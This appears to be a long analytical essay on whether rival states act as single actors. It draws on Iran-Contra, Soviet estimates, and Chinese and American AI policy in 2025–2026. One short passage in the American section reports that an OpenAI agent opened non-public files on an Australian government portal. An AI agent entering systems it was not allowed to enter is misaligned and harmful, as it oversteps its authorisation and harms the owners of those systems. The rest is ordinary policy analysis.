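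Iran's factions joined together to buy the arms. George Cave, a CIA officer who worked on the sales, testified that a coalition from three factions handled the purchases and that one participant was a "radical". A representative of Rafsanjani had told him that everyone took part "so that they couldn't come out and criticize it" (Los Angeles Times, *Iran Arms Buyers Included 'Radical,' CIA Aide Says*). The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that congressional investigators also found that two of the Iranians who met the Americans were members of the Revolutionary Guards, and that nobody had told Reagan he was arming the Guards. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Iran-Contra Affairs* also concludes that all factions had a part in the deals.

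"All factions" may be too strong, since Rafsanjani's representative had a reason to exaggerate his support. In November 1986 people close to Ayatollah Montazeri, Khomeini's designated successor, leaked the story to a Lebanese magazine, so at least one group was willing to sabotage the policy. American officials were right that Iranian politicians were rivals, but wrong about what divided them and which of them the arms would help.

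Some officials may not have cared much whether the moderates existed. The Tower Commission, which Reagan appointed to investigate, concluded that the sales were really meant to free the hostages, according to another Los Angeles Times (1987) report. If so, the claim about moderates served mainly to present a ransom as foreign policy. The ransom also worked badly, since kidnappers in Lebanon released three Americans during the sales but took three more.

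### Why the cases cannot be counted

American leaders and analysts have both underestimated and overestimated the unity of the Soviet government. Truman imagined a Politburo that could restrain Stalin, and Team B read a single strategy into an arsenal that competing Soviet ministries had helped to build. These episodes do not show which mistake is more common.

Writers remember these cases because something went wrong or seemed to. They rarely collect cases in which an analyst correctly said that a ministry and an army agreed. One cannot calculate an error rate without knowing how many assessments were correct.

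The better-known error may not be the more common one. Suppose that an agency assesses 100 governments that are united on some question and 100 that are divided. It wrongly sees unity in 30 of the divided governments and division in 10 of the united ones. Historians learn of only one in ten cases of false unity, because the error usually leads to nothing worse than a slightly larger military budget. They learn of half the cases of false division, because secret dealings with supposed moderates tend to end in public inquiries. Historians then know of three cases of false unity and five of false division, although false unity was three times as common.

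The archives create another bias. Historians know most about governments that lost wars or collapsed, and these may have been more divided than those that survived. Their officials also had unusual reasons to describe the past as they did. Heisenberg had to explain to the victors what he had been doing, and Soviet generals had to explain an arms build-up that their country could not afford. In addition, most of the observers in these cases were American, so the cases provide little evidence of how often Chinese or Russian analysts misread Washington.

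A researcher could do better by studying every declassified American estimate of Soviet strategic forces over several decades, including the unremarkable ones. One group of readers would record how united each estimate assumed the Soviet leadership to be. Another group, without seeing the estimates, would judge from Soviet records how united the leadership was on the same question. The comparison would give an error rate for one agency and one rival, though gaps in the Soviet records would leave many cases undecided. The same study is not yet possible for China because historians have only the estimates.

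## Who decides on AI in China, and whether they want the same thing

Outsiders cannot read the minutes of China's Politburo, so they have to judge Chinese AI policy from laws, budgets, speeches and what companies do. Many writers do not ask whose acts these are. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, a column for Axios, VandeHei (2026) claims that "the regime" worries most about AI turning against it. The evidence is an article by one minister, Chen Yixin, who runs the Ministry of State Security, which is responsible for guarding against such threats.

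### Who has power over what

The Chinese Communist Party has authority over the government. Xi Jinping leads the Party and its highest body, the Politburo Standing Committee. The ministries belong to the State Council, China's cabinet. The armed forces answer to a separate Party body, the Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs.

| Body | Main power over AI |
|---|---|
| Party leadership | Sets priorities, appoints senior officials and settles disputes that reach it |
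| National Development and Reform Commission (the planning commission) | Drafts five-year plans and promotes the use of AI in industry |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry) | Sets industrial standards and oversees the national AI fund with the finance ministry |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) | Decides which chatbots may serve the public and what they may say |
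| Foreign ministry | Explains Chinese policy to foreigners and takes part in AI diplomacy |
| Ministry of State Security | Hunts foreign spies and gathers intelligence |
| Armed forces | Run their own research and buy their own systems |
| Local governments | Hand out subsidies, land and cheap computing power |
| Firms | Build nearly all of the leading Chinese models |

These bodies have different jobs, so they have reasons to want different things. The Jamestown Foundation notes that rules from 2023 require providers of public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". The regulator will get the blame if a chatbot insults the Party, while the planning commission is more likely to get it if factories adopt AI too slowly. But a leader can also give departments different jobs as parts of one policy.

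### Fragmented authoritarianism under Xi

*Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of energy decisions by the American political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg, describes long bargaining among Chinese officials over projects such as the Three Gorges Dam on the Yangtze. Provinces downstream wanted protection from floods. Sichuan, upstream, would lose land and have to resettle people, while the port of Chongqing wanted a reservoir deep enough for large ships to reach it. A ministry and a province had the same rank, so neither could give the other orders. Disputes continued until the parties reached a deal or a top leader imposed one.

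Lieberthal later called this system *fragmented authoritarianism*. It is authoritarian because voters cannot remove the leaders, and fragmented because below those leaders no body can make the others comply. He warned that most of the evidence came from economic policy. The Party might be much less fragmented in how it handles the army, propaganda or appointments.

Since 2012 Xi has moved many decisions from the State Council to Party commissions, several of which he chairs. The Party created one for national security in 2013 and one for science and technology in 2023. China Policy's *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan* describes how the security commission has brought technology, data and other fields under central Party control. Greitens (2025), a political scientist who studies Chinese security policy, finds that Chen's ministry has also become more visible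 and apparently more influential under Xi.

Bargaining over AI policy has continued more than ten years into Xi's rule. In April 2023 the internet regulator published draft rules that would have made AI companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data. After companies and legal scholars objected, seven government bodies jointly issued a softer version in July, which asked companies to take effective steps to improve their data and exempted systems not offered to the public. The change could have been a compromise between ministries or ordinary consultation by a government that had not made up its mind.

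A general law on AI has made less progress. The State Council has been working on one since mid-2023, according to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke in The Wire China. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen was still calling for faster work on AI legislation. Either the ministries cannot agree, or the leaders prefer to wait until they understand the technology better.

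Xi can settle disputes more easily than his predecessors could, but he has no more time than they had. Fragmented authoritarianism is therefore a poor guide to the questions he has personally decided, though it is probably still a good guide to the many he has not. His centralisation of power has also made it riskier for officials to disagree in public, so outsiders would see fewer disputes even if officials disagreed as often as before.

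### The case for a common goal

In 2017 the State Council published a plan for China to reach a world-leading level in AI by 2030. In August 2025 it added AI Plus, a policy for spreading AI through science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. The policy aims to have smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) in use across more than 90 per cent of these fields by 2030. VandeHei counts 52 mentions of AI in the five-year plan of March 2026, about five times as many as in the previous one. The planning commission promised in November to deepen AI Plus, as China Daily reported in *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

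American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes the money behind the plans, including a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) and a Bank of China programme worth a trillion yuan. A network of data centres in the energy-rich west serves companies on the coast. Provinces that want money from the national fund usually have to contribute their own, which gives local officials a reason to follow central priorities.

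Xi has personally set the direction of China's AI policy. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, he stressed self-reliance and called for AI hardware and software that China could control on its own, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy. Beijing Review's *Xi delivers keynote speech at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) records that he spoke there in person on 17 July. According to Mint, he wanted AI to remain "always under human control". He also objected to countries stretching the idea of national security too far, a hint at American chip controls.

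Officials can also push companies towards the most advanced systems. When the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a system that finds security flaws in software, "Beijing" reacted with alarm and pressed Chinese companies to match it, according to Mint. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, said it had done so. If the report is right, this is better evidence of common direction than most speeches, because it links an official request to a private company's later actions. But Z.AI probably had commercial reasons to build such a system anyway.

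*Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes the strongest claim for Chinese unity. It holds that the Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector" and treats advanced AI as an instrument of political control, economic dominance and great-power competition. The Party does have legal and informal means to make a company obey. But *Red Lines* also counts at least seven Chinese developers of capable models, and these compete for the same customers, engineers and chips. The Party's power to command them all does not mean they are all carrying out a single plan.

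Yu (2026) gives a milder account in *China's Approach to AI*. She starts from an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show", and calls the resulting system managed pluralism. The state supplies energy, data centres, trained people and a protected market for Chinese chips, then lets companies compete. In her account, rivalry between firms is part of the policy, like the competition between the teams that the US Navy set to work on the Polaris missile.

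All of this supports a common wish for China to be strong in AI and to depend less on foreigners. A ministry that wants robots in factories, a general who wants better drones and a founder who wants to build AGI can all share that wish, but it does not determine which of them should get the chips when there are too few.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued in 2025 that China was not racing to AGI. They wrote that most influential policy advisers doubted AGI was near, that the top leaders had not made it a national target, and that there were no signs of a large state project like the Manhattan Project. The government was instead promoting the use of AI to help the economy move away from cheap exports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers do not have AGI as their goal (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). His Brookings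 article, *China is running multiple AI races*, describes developers who compete in other ways, partly because of shortages and partly because of official policy.

Company founders talk differently. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors at a closed meeting in May 2026 that he was committed to building AGI, according to a leaked transcript that Thompson (2026) cites in *How China Thinks About AI*. Semafor reported that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of all its departments to pursue AGI, and that Zhipu planned to spend the proceeds of a share listing on the same goal. In July Zhipu's co-founder, Tang Jie, told employees that the company would spend two years on AI systems that can improve themselves.

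Martin Chorzempa, an economist whom Thompson interviewed, concludes that Chinese firms take AGI more seriously than most observers believe, though he calls himself an outlier. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Xi sees AI as helping a huge range of industries. The two statements are compatible because Chorzempa is describing firms and Sheehan is describing Xi.

A founder's declaration is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Ambitious engineers like to work on AGI and investors like to fund it, so a founder has reason to promise it even if he doubts he can deliver. Liang's remarks are more credible because he made them in private, but he was still talking to investors.

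Even people who say they want AGI may mean different things by it. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese scientists mostly expect it to come slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to expect software that rapidly improves itself. She suggests that each side imagines the version that suits its resources, which are factories in China and chips in the United States. An American who reads "AGI" in a Chinese company's plans may therefore misunderstand what the company intends to build.

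The way officials distribute computing power is also evidence against a government race to AGI. A government that wanted AGI as soon as possible would probably concentrate its best chips in one or two laboratories. If 100,000 chips were instead divided equally among the 31 provincial-level governments of mainland China, each would get about 3,200, far too few to compete with the largest American clusters. The real division is less even, but RAND found that chips were allocated to companies inefficiently, and the government's plan to link data centres into one network is partly meant to fix this.

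Local governments add to the variety of goals. Many issue vouchers that cover 30 to 60 per cent of a company's spending on rented computing power. American Affairs reports that a standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but that Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. The city of Beijing refunds 40 per cent of the cost for Chinese chips and 30 per cent for foreign ones. Hangzhou pays a company 1 million yuan for releasing a model openly and 5 million for a product that factories can use, but none of these schemes rewards a company for getting closer to AGI.

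Some of this waste may be deliberate. Local officials win promotion through visible success in fields the central government has chosen, and other cities copy whatever works. Leaders who are unsure which approach will succeed could reasonably fund several. American Affairs interprets the evidence this way and concludes that the central government has not yet settled on an approach to AI. If that is right, "China is racing to AGI" and "China has decided against AGI" are both wrong as descriptions of the government.

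Officials also weigh speed against self-reliance, which is reportedly why they have kept the H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong. RAND describes the same trade-off inside companies, which must choose between improving their models quickly and protecting themselves against sanctions.

An outsider could easily mistake a difference in official statistics for a disagreement between Chinese agencies. On 1 December 2026, Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* gave a planning commission figure showing that AI had reached more than 80 per cent of "key industries". At about the same time, an industry ministry official said that just over 30 per cent of large manufacturers were using AI, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber in *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı*. The two offices were probably counting different things. Both figures can be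 right if the first counts an industry once some of its firms use AI.

### One week in September 2026

On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development and for measures to keep China behind. Over the next two days Chinese officials made statements that many foreign reporters contrasted with one another. The table lists these statements alongside Xi's July speech.

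| Speaker | Audience | Danger named | What he or it asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, 17 July | An international conference | Loss of human control, and overuse of "national security" | Human control and fewer restrictions |
| State security minister Chen Yixin, 13 September | Readers of the internet regulator's magazine | Hostile use of AI against Party rule, infrastructure and secrets | Stricter oversight, new laws and more research on chips |
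| Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, 14 September | Reporters | Talk of a Chinese threat | International cooperation |
| Internet regulator, 14 September | Developers and users of AI | Systems that deceive people or act on their behalf | Safety measures |

An article in Mint called these "competing messages", because the foreign ministry had dismissed American warnings as fear-mongering while the security minister issued a warning of his own. Whether they conflict depends on what Guo was dismissing. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report, says a reporter asked him whether China's AI industry threatened the United States, and he replied that "threat narratives" and "malicious competition" would make it harder for countries to regulate AI together. The other Mint report, from the Wall Street Journal,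 says the ministry used "fearmongering" to describe American calls to slow down.

Guo does not deny that AI is dangerous in either version. Denying it would have contradicted the internet regulator, whose 2025 safety framework warned that AI might one day compete with humanity for control. A government can believe AI is dangerous and still reject a foreign company's remedy, especially one that includes keeping that government behind.

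Chen's warning also differed from the American ones. He mainly feared what hostile people might do with AI, such as spreading false videos or attacking computer networks. According to Martin (2026), *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, he named two American models, Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of growing danger but did not allege that anyone had used them against China. Like Xi and the foreign ministry, he objected to foreign restrictions on technology. He wanted policy to stay "application-oriented" (translated in Cowhig, 2026, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*), so he was not asking the planning commission to stop.

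Chen may not have been answering Amodei either. His article did not mention the American calls for a slowdown, and there was no sign of coordinated timing, according to Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). His ministry had issued a similar warning in July 2025, according to Global Times in *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025). Chen had written about AI in war for the Party journal Qiushi in April 2026, as Trivium China reported in *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026). He had also published an article in the regulator's magazine in September 2025, according to Jiang (2025) in *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*. The regulator had issued earlier versions of its framework during China's yearly cybersecurity week in September 2024 and September 2025, so the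 annual schedule may explain much of the coincidence.

So the statements could come from officials who disagree, from officials who follow one line before different audiences, or from offices that were each doing their usual work in the same week. Some kinds of evidence would help to tell these apart:

- **Answers to the same question.** If the foreign ministry told foreign diplomats that AI could never escape human control, and the regulator told them that it might, that would suggest disagreement or at least poor coordination.
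- **Decisions that cost somebody something.** If Chen's ministry gained the power to delay new models and the industry ministry then got exemptions for its favourite companies, an outsider could infer a struggle. A speech costs much less.
- **Changes between drafts.** The softening of the 2023 rules showed more about competing interests than any of the September statements.
- **Instructions from above.** A leaked order that told each office what to say would support the idea of one line, though it would not show that the officials believed it.

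Shared phrases are weaker evidence that officials want the same thing. Chen quoted Xi throughout, but every Chinese minister has to, even one trying to change the policy. Chen also asked for closer coordination among departments, which may mean that coordination was poor or may just be something ministers always ask for.

On this evidence, the ministries are more likely to share a common line and divide the work than to disagree about whether AI is dangerous. Officials may well disagree about how strictly to regulate companies and which office should do it, but the September statements barely address this. An American negotiator who tried to win over a "cautious" security ministry against a "dismissive" foreign ministry would probably have misread both. Chen's caution was largely about the United States, and the foreign ministry was preparing for talks on AI. Tsinghua CISS's *Development,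 Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) traces those talks to an agreement between Xi and Trump in May.

### The armed forces

Military AI needs separate treatment because the army has its own chain of command and budget, and a clearer purpose. In his report to the Party congress in October 2022, Xi called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". Chen argued in his September article that whoever makes better use of algorithms to find and strike targets will gain the initiative in battle, and pointed to American use of AI in the war with Iran. There is little sign that anyone with influence in China opposes military AI.

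The army buys its AI from many sellers. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024, and reported in 2025 that more than 1,500 organisations had won at least one contract. State-owned defence groups were the leading suppliers, but about three quarters of the 338 organisations with two or more contracts were private companies or universities from outside the traditional defence industry. This supports part of CNAS's claim, since there is little separation between civilian and military AI, but it doesn't show that the sellers share the army's goals.

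The army's use of a company's model is weaker evidence still. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen military tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek. Because DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, army engineers can use them whether or not Liang wants them to. The tenders mostly concern narrower tasks, such as controlling drones, spotting targets and helping commanders choose between plans, and none of this buying amounts to a search for AGI.

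Xi has meanwhile removed much of the high command. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and of Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. The army's newspaper accused both men of undermining Xi's authority over the armed forces. Only Xi and one general remained of the commission's seven members from 2022.

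The purges can be read as evidence of unity, because Xi dismissed the country's most powerful generals without visible resistance. But he had appointed or promoted these men himself and then decided he could not rely on them, which is equally evidence of division. Both readings may be right at different times, if Xi removed officers because the army was not following him and it now follows him more closely. The public accusations were about corruption and loyalty rather than military AI, so they are weak evidence of whether the generals disagreed with Xi on it.

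The effect on procurement is clearer. In 2023 the department that buys the army's equipment asked the public to report corruption in contracts going back to 2017. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that the arms revenues of China's largest weapons companies fell by 10 per cent in 2024, and attributed the fall to corruption cases that had led officials to postpone or cancel major contracts. The government still wanted the weapons, but some of the people buying and selling them had apparently been acting for their own gain. An analyst who saw only the falling revenues might have wrongly concluded that the government had chosen restraint.

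### The wording of American assessments

In their annual joint threat assessment, American intelligence agencies judge that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030" (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). They made the same claim in the 2025 edition, as Dawn reported. In the 2026 edition, they support it with one more sentence, stating that China is using its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships to spread the use of AI at home and abroad.

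That sentence is evidence that people in China are adopting AI quickly with government help, but it isn't evidence of an aim to displace anyone. The agencies may have secret evidence, but the date suggests that they are relying on the State Council's 2017 plan. The State Council wanted China to reach a world-leading level and become the world's *zhuyao* ("primary" or "major") centre of AI innovation, but did not mention overtaking the United States. China would have to displace the United States to become the primary centre, whereas both countries could be major centres.

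The same agencies are more careful about naming actors when they write about drugs. Their section on fentanyl, unlike the one on AI, distinguishes the government from companies. They write that "Beijing" agreed to stop the flow of certain chemicals and sent a notice to "China-based companies".

An article in The National Interest, *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026), argues that the agencies' assessment understates cyber risks and China's strategy towards Taiwan. It opens by claiming that America's adversaries are "counting on" the United States to underestimate them. This opening attributes the same hope to several governments, but the complaint about cyber risks could still be correct.

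In its December 2025 report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon wrote that China "expects to be able to fight and win a war on Taiwan" by the end of 2027. Describing China as a single actor is easier to defend here, because the army has one commander and Xi has set goals for 2027. But Xi can order the army to be ready without expecting it to win. In February 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi had told the army to be ready by 2027, and that Xi and his generals doubted whether they could carry out an invasion. They may have become more confident since then, but Xi has just removed most of his high command and may also have new doubts.

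The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went furthest on AGI, recommending in November 2024 a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach it first. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission's nearly 800-page report offered no evidence of such a race. The later statements by Liang and Tang give Helberg's claim more support, but only if "China" means a few companies.

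| Claim | Wording that the public evidence supports |
|---|---|
| China aims to displace the United States as AI leader by 2030 | In 2017 the State Council set a target of world-leading AI by 2030, and ministries now mostly promote its use in industry |
| China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027 | Xi has told the army to be ready by 2027, and outsiders do not know whether he expects it to win |
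| China is racing towards AGI | Several Chinese companies say that they want to build AGI, and the government helps them without having made it a national goal |

The narrower wording is not always more reassuring. A reader of the third row might still worry that the government will adopt the companies' goal once one of them gets close to achieving it, and the official reaction to Mythos suggests this could happen quickly.

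## Who decides on AI in the United States, and how claims about China are used there

A Chinese analyst studying American AI policy would have far more to read than an American studying China, because American officials, judges and company heads argue in public. She might start with the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan. Its opening claim, quoted in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, is that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". Another passage, quoted by the law and national security website Lawfare, compares this race to the space race and calls winning it imperative.

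The Action Plan gives her better grounds for attributing a single goal to the United States than China's 2017 plan gives American intelligence agencies for attributing one to China, since the 2017 plan does not mention overtaking the United States. But the Action Plan records what one White House wanted in one month, and much of what Americans did in 2026 is hard to reconcile with it.

### What Americans did in 2026

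When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development in September, leaders at OpenAI and Google also supported a coordinated slowdown (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for a slower pace. Other company heads wanted faster development. In August, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

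Trump refused to slow down. He wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this position even with Xi Jinping's. Garekar reports that Trump and his allies dismissed the warnings as overblown or self-serving, and that Congress was too divided to act.

At the end of September, however, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a first meeting of a board committee by 31 January 2027.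 The accord is consistent with Trump's refusal because it does not require anyone to slow down, but it is harder to reconcile with his dismissal of the warnings.

Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members. In November the Justice Department launched a similarly named task force to protect American AI from foreign agents and criminals. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) adds that Trump says he is banning the term "artificial intelligence" in favour of "super intelligence". If every agency and company adopts his term, foreign analysts should treat that as good evidence that he is in charge, but poor evidence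 of what those agencies and companies want. Americans should read a Chinese minister's quotations from Xi the same way.

Meanwhile, states passed their own AI laws. California has required developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans since January 2026, and a similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027. In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to ban such state laws for ten years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts how supporters of the ban warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

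US chip export policy has changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier rules, as the technology analyst Paul Triolo recounts in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. The government reversed the ban that July and allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in December. In November 2026 it tightened the rules again, for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies.

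### An order cancelled and replaced

On 21 May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. The order would have set up a voluntary system in which companies let the government check advanced models for security risks before release. Trump told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead. He did not say which parts of the order he objected to (Freifeld, Godoy and colleagues, 2026, *Trump delays AI order over concerns about China race*).

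Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order* reports another explanation from anonymous insiders, who said that Elon Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, had told Trump at the last minute that the system could slow a technology on which the American economy depends. Both explanations could be true, because a president can worry about China and also listen to executives who worry about their products. But an analyst who had only Trump's public words would have seen a state reacting to its rival and missed the people who had pressed him.

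Trump issued a new order less than two weeks later. The draft he cancelled would have asked companies to submit models 90 days before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the new one asks them to give the government up to 30 days. That looks like a compromise between officials who wanted testing and executives who did not, but Trump may also have changed his own mind. Serena Booth, a computer scientist who once advised a Senate committee, told the Los Angeles Times that the "whiplash" came from competing factions in the administration (*Trump calls off AI executive order*, 2026). She had worked for Democrats and was judging from outside, though Engadget's report that the delay surprised White House officials gives her account some support.

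Another draft order would have created a self-regulatory body for the leading developers. It circulated inside the administration and then stalled, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Outsiders cannot tell whether opponents blocked it or its supporters lost interest.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but they later disagreed over its terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude. On 3 March, Pete Hegseth, who runs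 the Pentagon, designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws, which allowed him to keep its products out of military contracts.

Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. In August a federal judge in California found one designation unlawful and an unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, according to a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic has challenged that ruling.

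The judges in the two cases applied different legal definitions, though a foreign analyst could easily mistake their rulings for a quarrel between courts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, whereas the law in the Washington case covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic had acted without a bad motive, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). It held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse a task during an operation.

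The president and the Pentagon agreed about Anthropic, so the dispute is not evidence of a split between them. Other officials dealt with the company on different matters. In April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the head of the central bank, called in Wall Street executives to warn them about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Los Angeles Times reports that some of Trump's allies then looked for ways to get such tools to trusted security experts. Four days after the appeals court's ruling, Anthropic signed the White House accord. American officials may have seen the company as unreliable in battle but useful to banks, which would be a consistent position, or they may not have coordinated.

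The dispute does count against the idea that Washington directs the American laboratories. If the government could have ordered Anthropic to accept its terms, Hegseth would not have needed to exclude the company. The exclusion also deprived the military of a product it was using. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites reports that officers planned the 2026 operations against Iran with a version of Claude that was about 20 months old. Most of that planning probably came before Trump's order, so it does not show that anyone disobeyed him.

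### Looking for one American goal

Suppose the Chinese analyst now tries out possible goals against these facts.

| Possible single goal | Acts that fit | Acts that fit badly |
|---|---|---|
| Build AGI before China does | The refusal to slow down | Selling H200 chips to China, excluding a leading developer from military work |
| Hold back Chinese technology | The H20 ban, the rule on overseas data centres | Selling H200 chips |
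| Make the world depend on American technology | Selling H200 chips | The H20 ban, the rule on overseas data centres |
| Protect the profits of AI companies | Cancelling the May order, selling H200 chips | The June order, excluding Anthropic |
| Make AI companies obey the president | Excluding Anthropic, the White House accord | Cancelling the May order at the companies' request |

None of them fits all of these acts, even without counting those of the states, Congress and the courts. "Dominance" does fit, because almost any of the acts could serve it in some way, so it does not help her predict whether the Commerce Department will approve the next chip licence.

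American officials still speak of a race with China, but they have changed what they mean by winning it. Transformer reports that people in the Biden administration increasingly feared that whoever reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance. Under Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction that events had disproved, and Sacks said that winning meant having the world run on American technology instead of China's. The goal of reaching AGI first is a reason to withhold chips, while the goal of spreading American technology is a reason to sell them. In October 2025, Phenomenal World described the consensus behind chip controls as breaking down, partly because American technology companies wanted to earn more abroad.

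She might then make the opposite mistake of treating Amodei, Altman and the employees who signed the letter as a faction that China could work with. People who want AI development to slow down in the United States may also want a larger lead over China, and Amodei's proposal included measures to keep China behind.

Chinese officials have often attributed a single goal to the United States. *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, a foreign ministry paper from February 2023, describes American politics, armed force, finance, technology and culture as instruments of one drive for hegemony, and gives the chip controls as an example. The next month Xi said that Western countries led by the United States were trying to contain and suppress China in every way. But in January 2021, on the day Joe Biden took office, the ministry announced sanctions on 28 officials of the outgoing Trump administration, whom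 it described as anti-China politicians pursuing selfish interests. It blamed a faction when it hoped for better relations with a new president, and blamed the whole country two years later, after Biden had restricted chip exports. Statements like these are written for foreigners, so they may not match what Chinese officials tell one another.

Some acts that come from inside a country serve no goal of its government. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's AI agents opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. No part of the American government had chosen this, and the act is attributed to the company's agent rather than to the United States. But an Australian investigator who knew only that the intruder came from an American network might reasonably have suspected American intelligence.

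### Snyder on coalitions and exaggerated threats

Why do so many American groups describe China as a single racer when they themselves want such different things? The political scientist Jack Snyder offered a general answer in *Myths of Empire* (1991), which tries to explain why great powers so often expand until they have provoked more enemies than they can handle.

Snyder started from groups that each gain from one kind of expansion or armament, such as a navy that wants ships or steelmakers that want to sell armour plate. The gains go to a few people, who therefore organise to get them, while the costs are spread over taxpayers who barely notice each programme. No such group is strong enough to govern alone, so each backs the others' programmes in return for support for its own, and together they commit the state to more than any of them wanted.

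His main example was Germany before 1914. Landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which harmed Russian exporters. The navy and heavy industry wanted a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain. The army wanted a plan to attack France quickly through Belgium. Each policy had its own supporters, but together they helped unite Russia, Britain and France against Germany, an outcome hardly anyone in Berlin had intended.

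A coalition like this cannot tell the public that its policy is a bargain among interest groups, so its members need a justification that appeals to the national interest. Snyder called these justifications myths of empire. According to these myths, the rival is implacably hostile, small losses lead to large ones, and attack is safer than defence. The coalition's members are persuasive partly because they know the most about the subject. For example, a journalist checking a claim about enemy battleships will probably have to ask the navy.

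A unified rival is more useful to such a coalition than a divided one. If Chinese firms are mainly competing for customers, there is no deadline. If Chinese officials disagree, American diplomats might gain by waiting or negotiating. But if a single planner will exploit every month of American delay, there is no time to wait or negotiate, and any American who proposes a delay seems to be helping that planner.

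Snyder allowed that leaders who repeat a myth may believe it, having grown up on their predecessors' propaganda. Leaders who don't believe it may still face voters who do. He called both effects blowback. He also expected democracies to correct such myths more easily, since the people harmed by them can vote and critics can publish.

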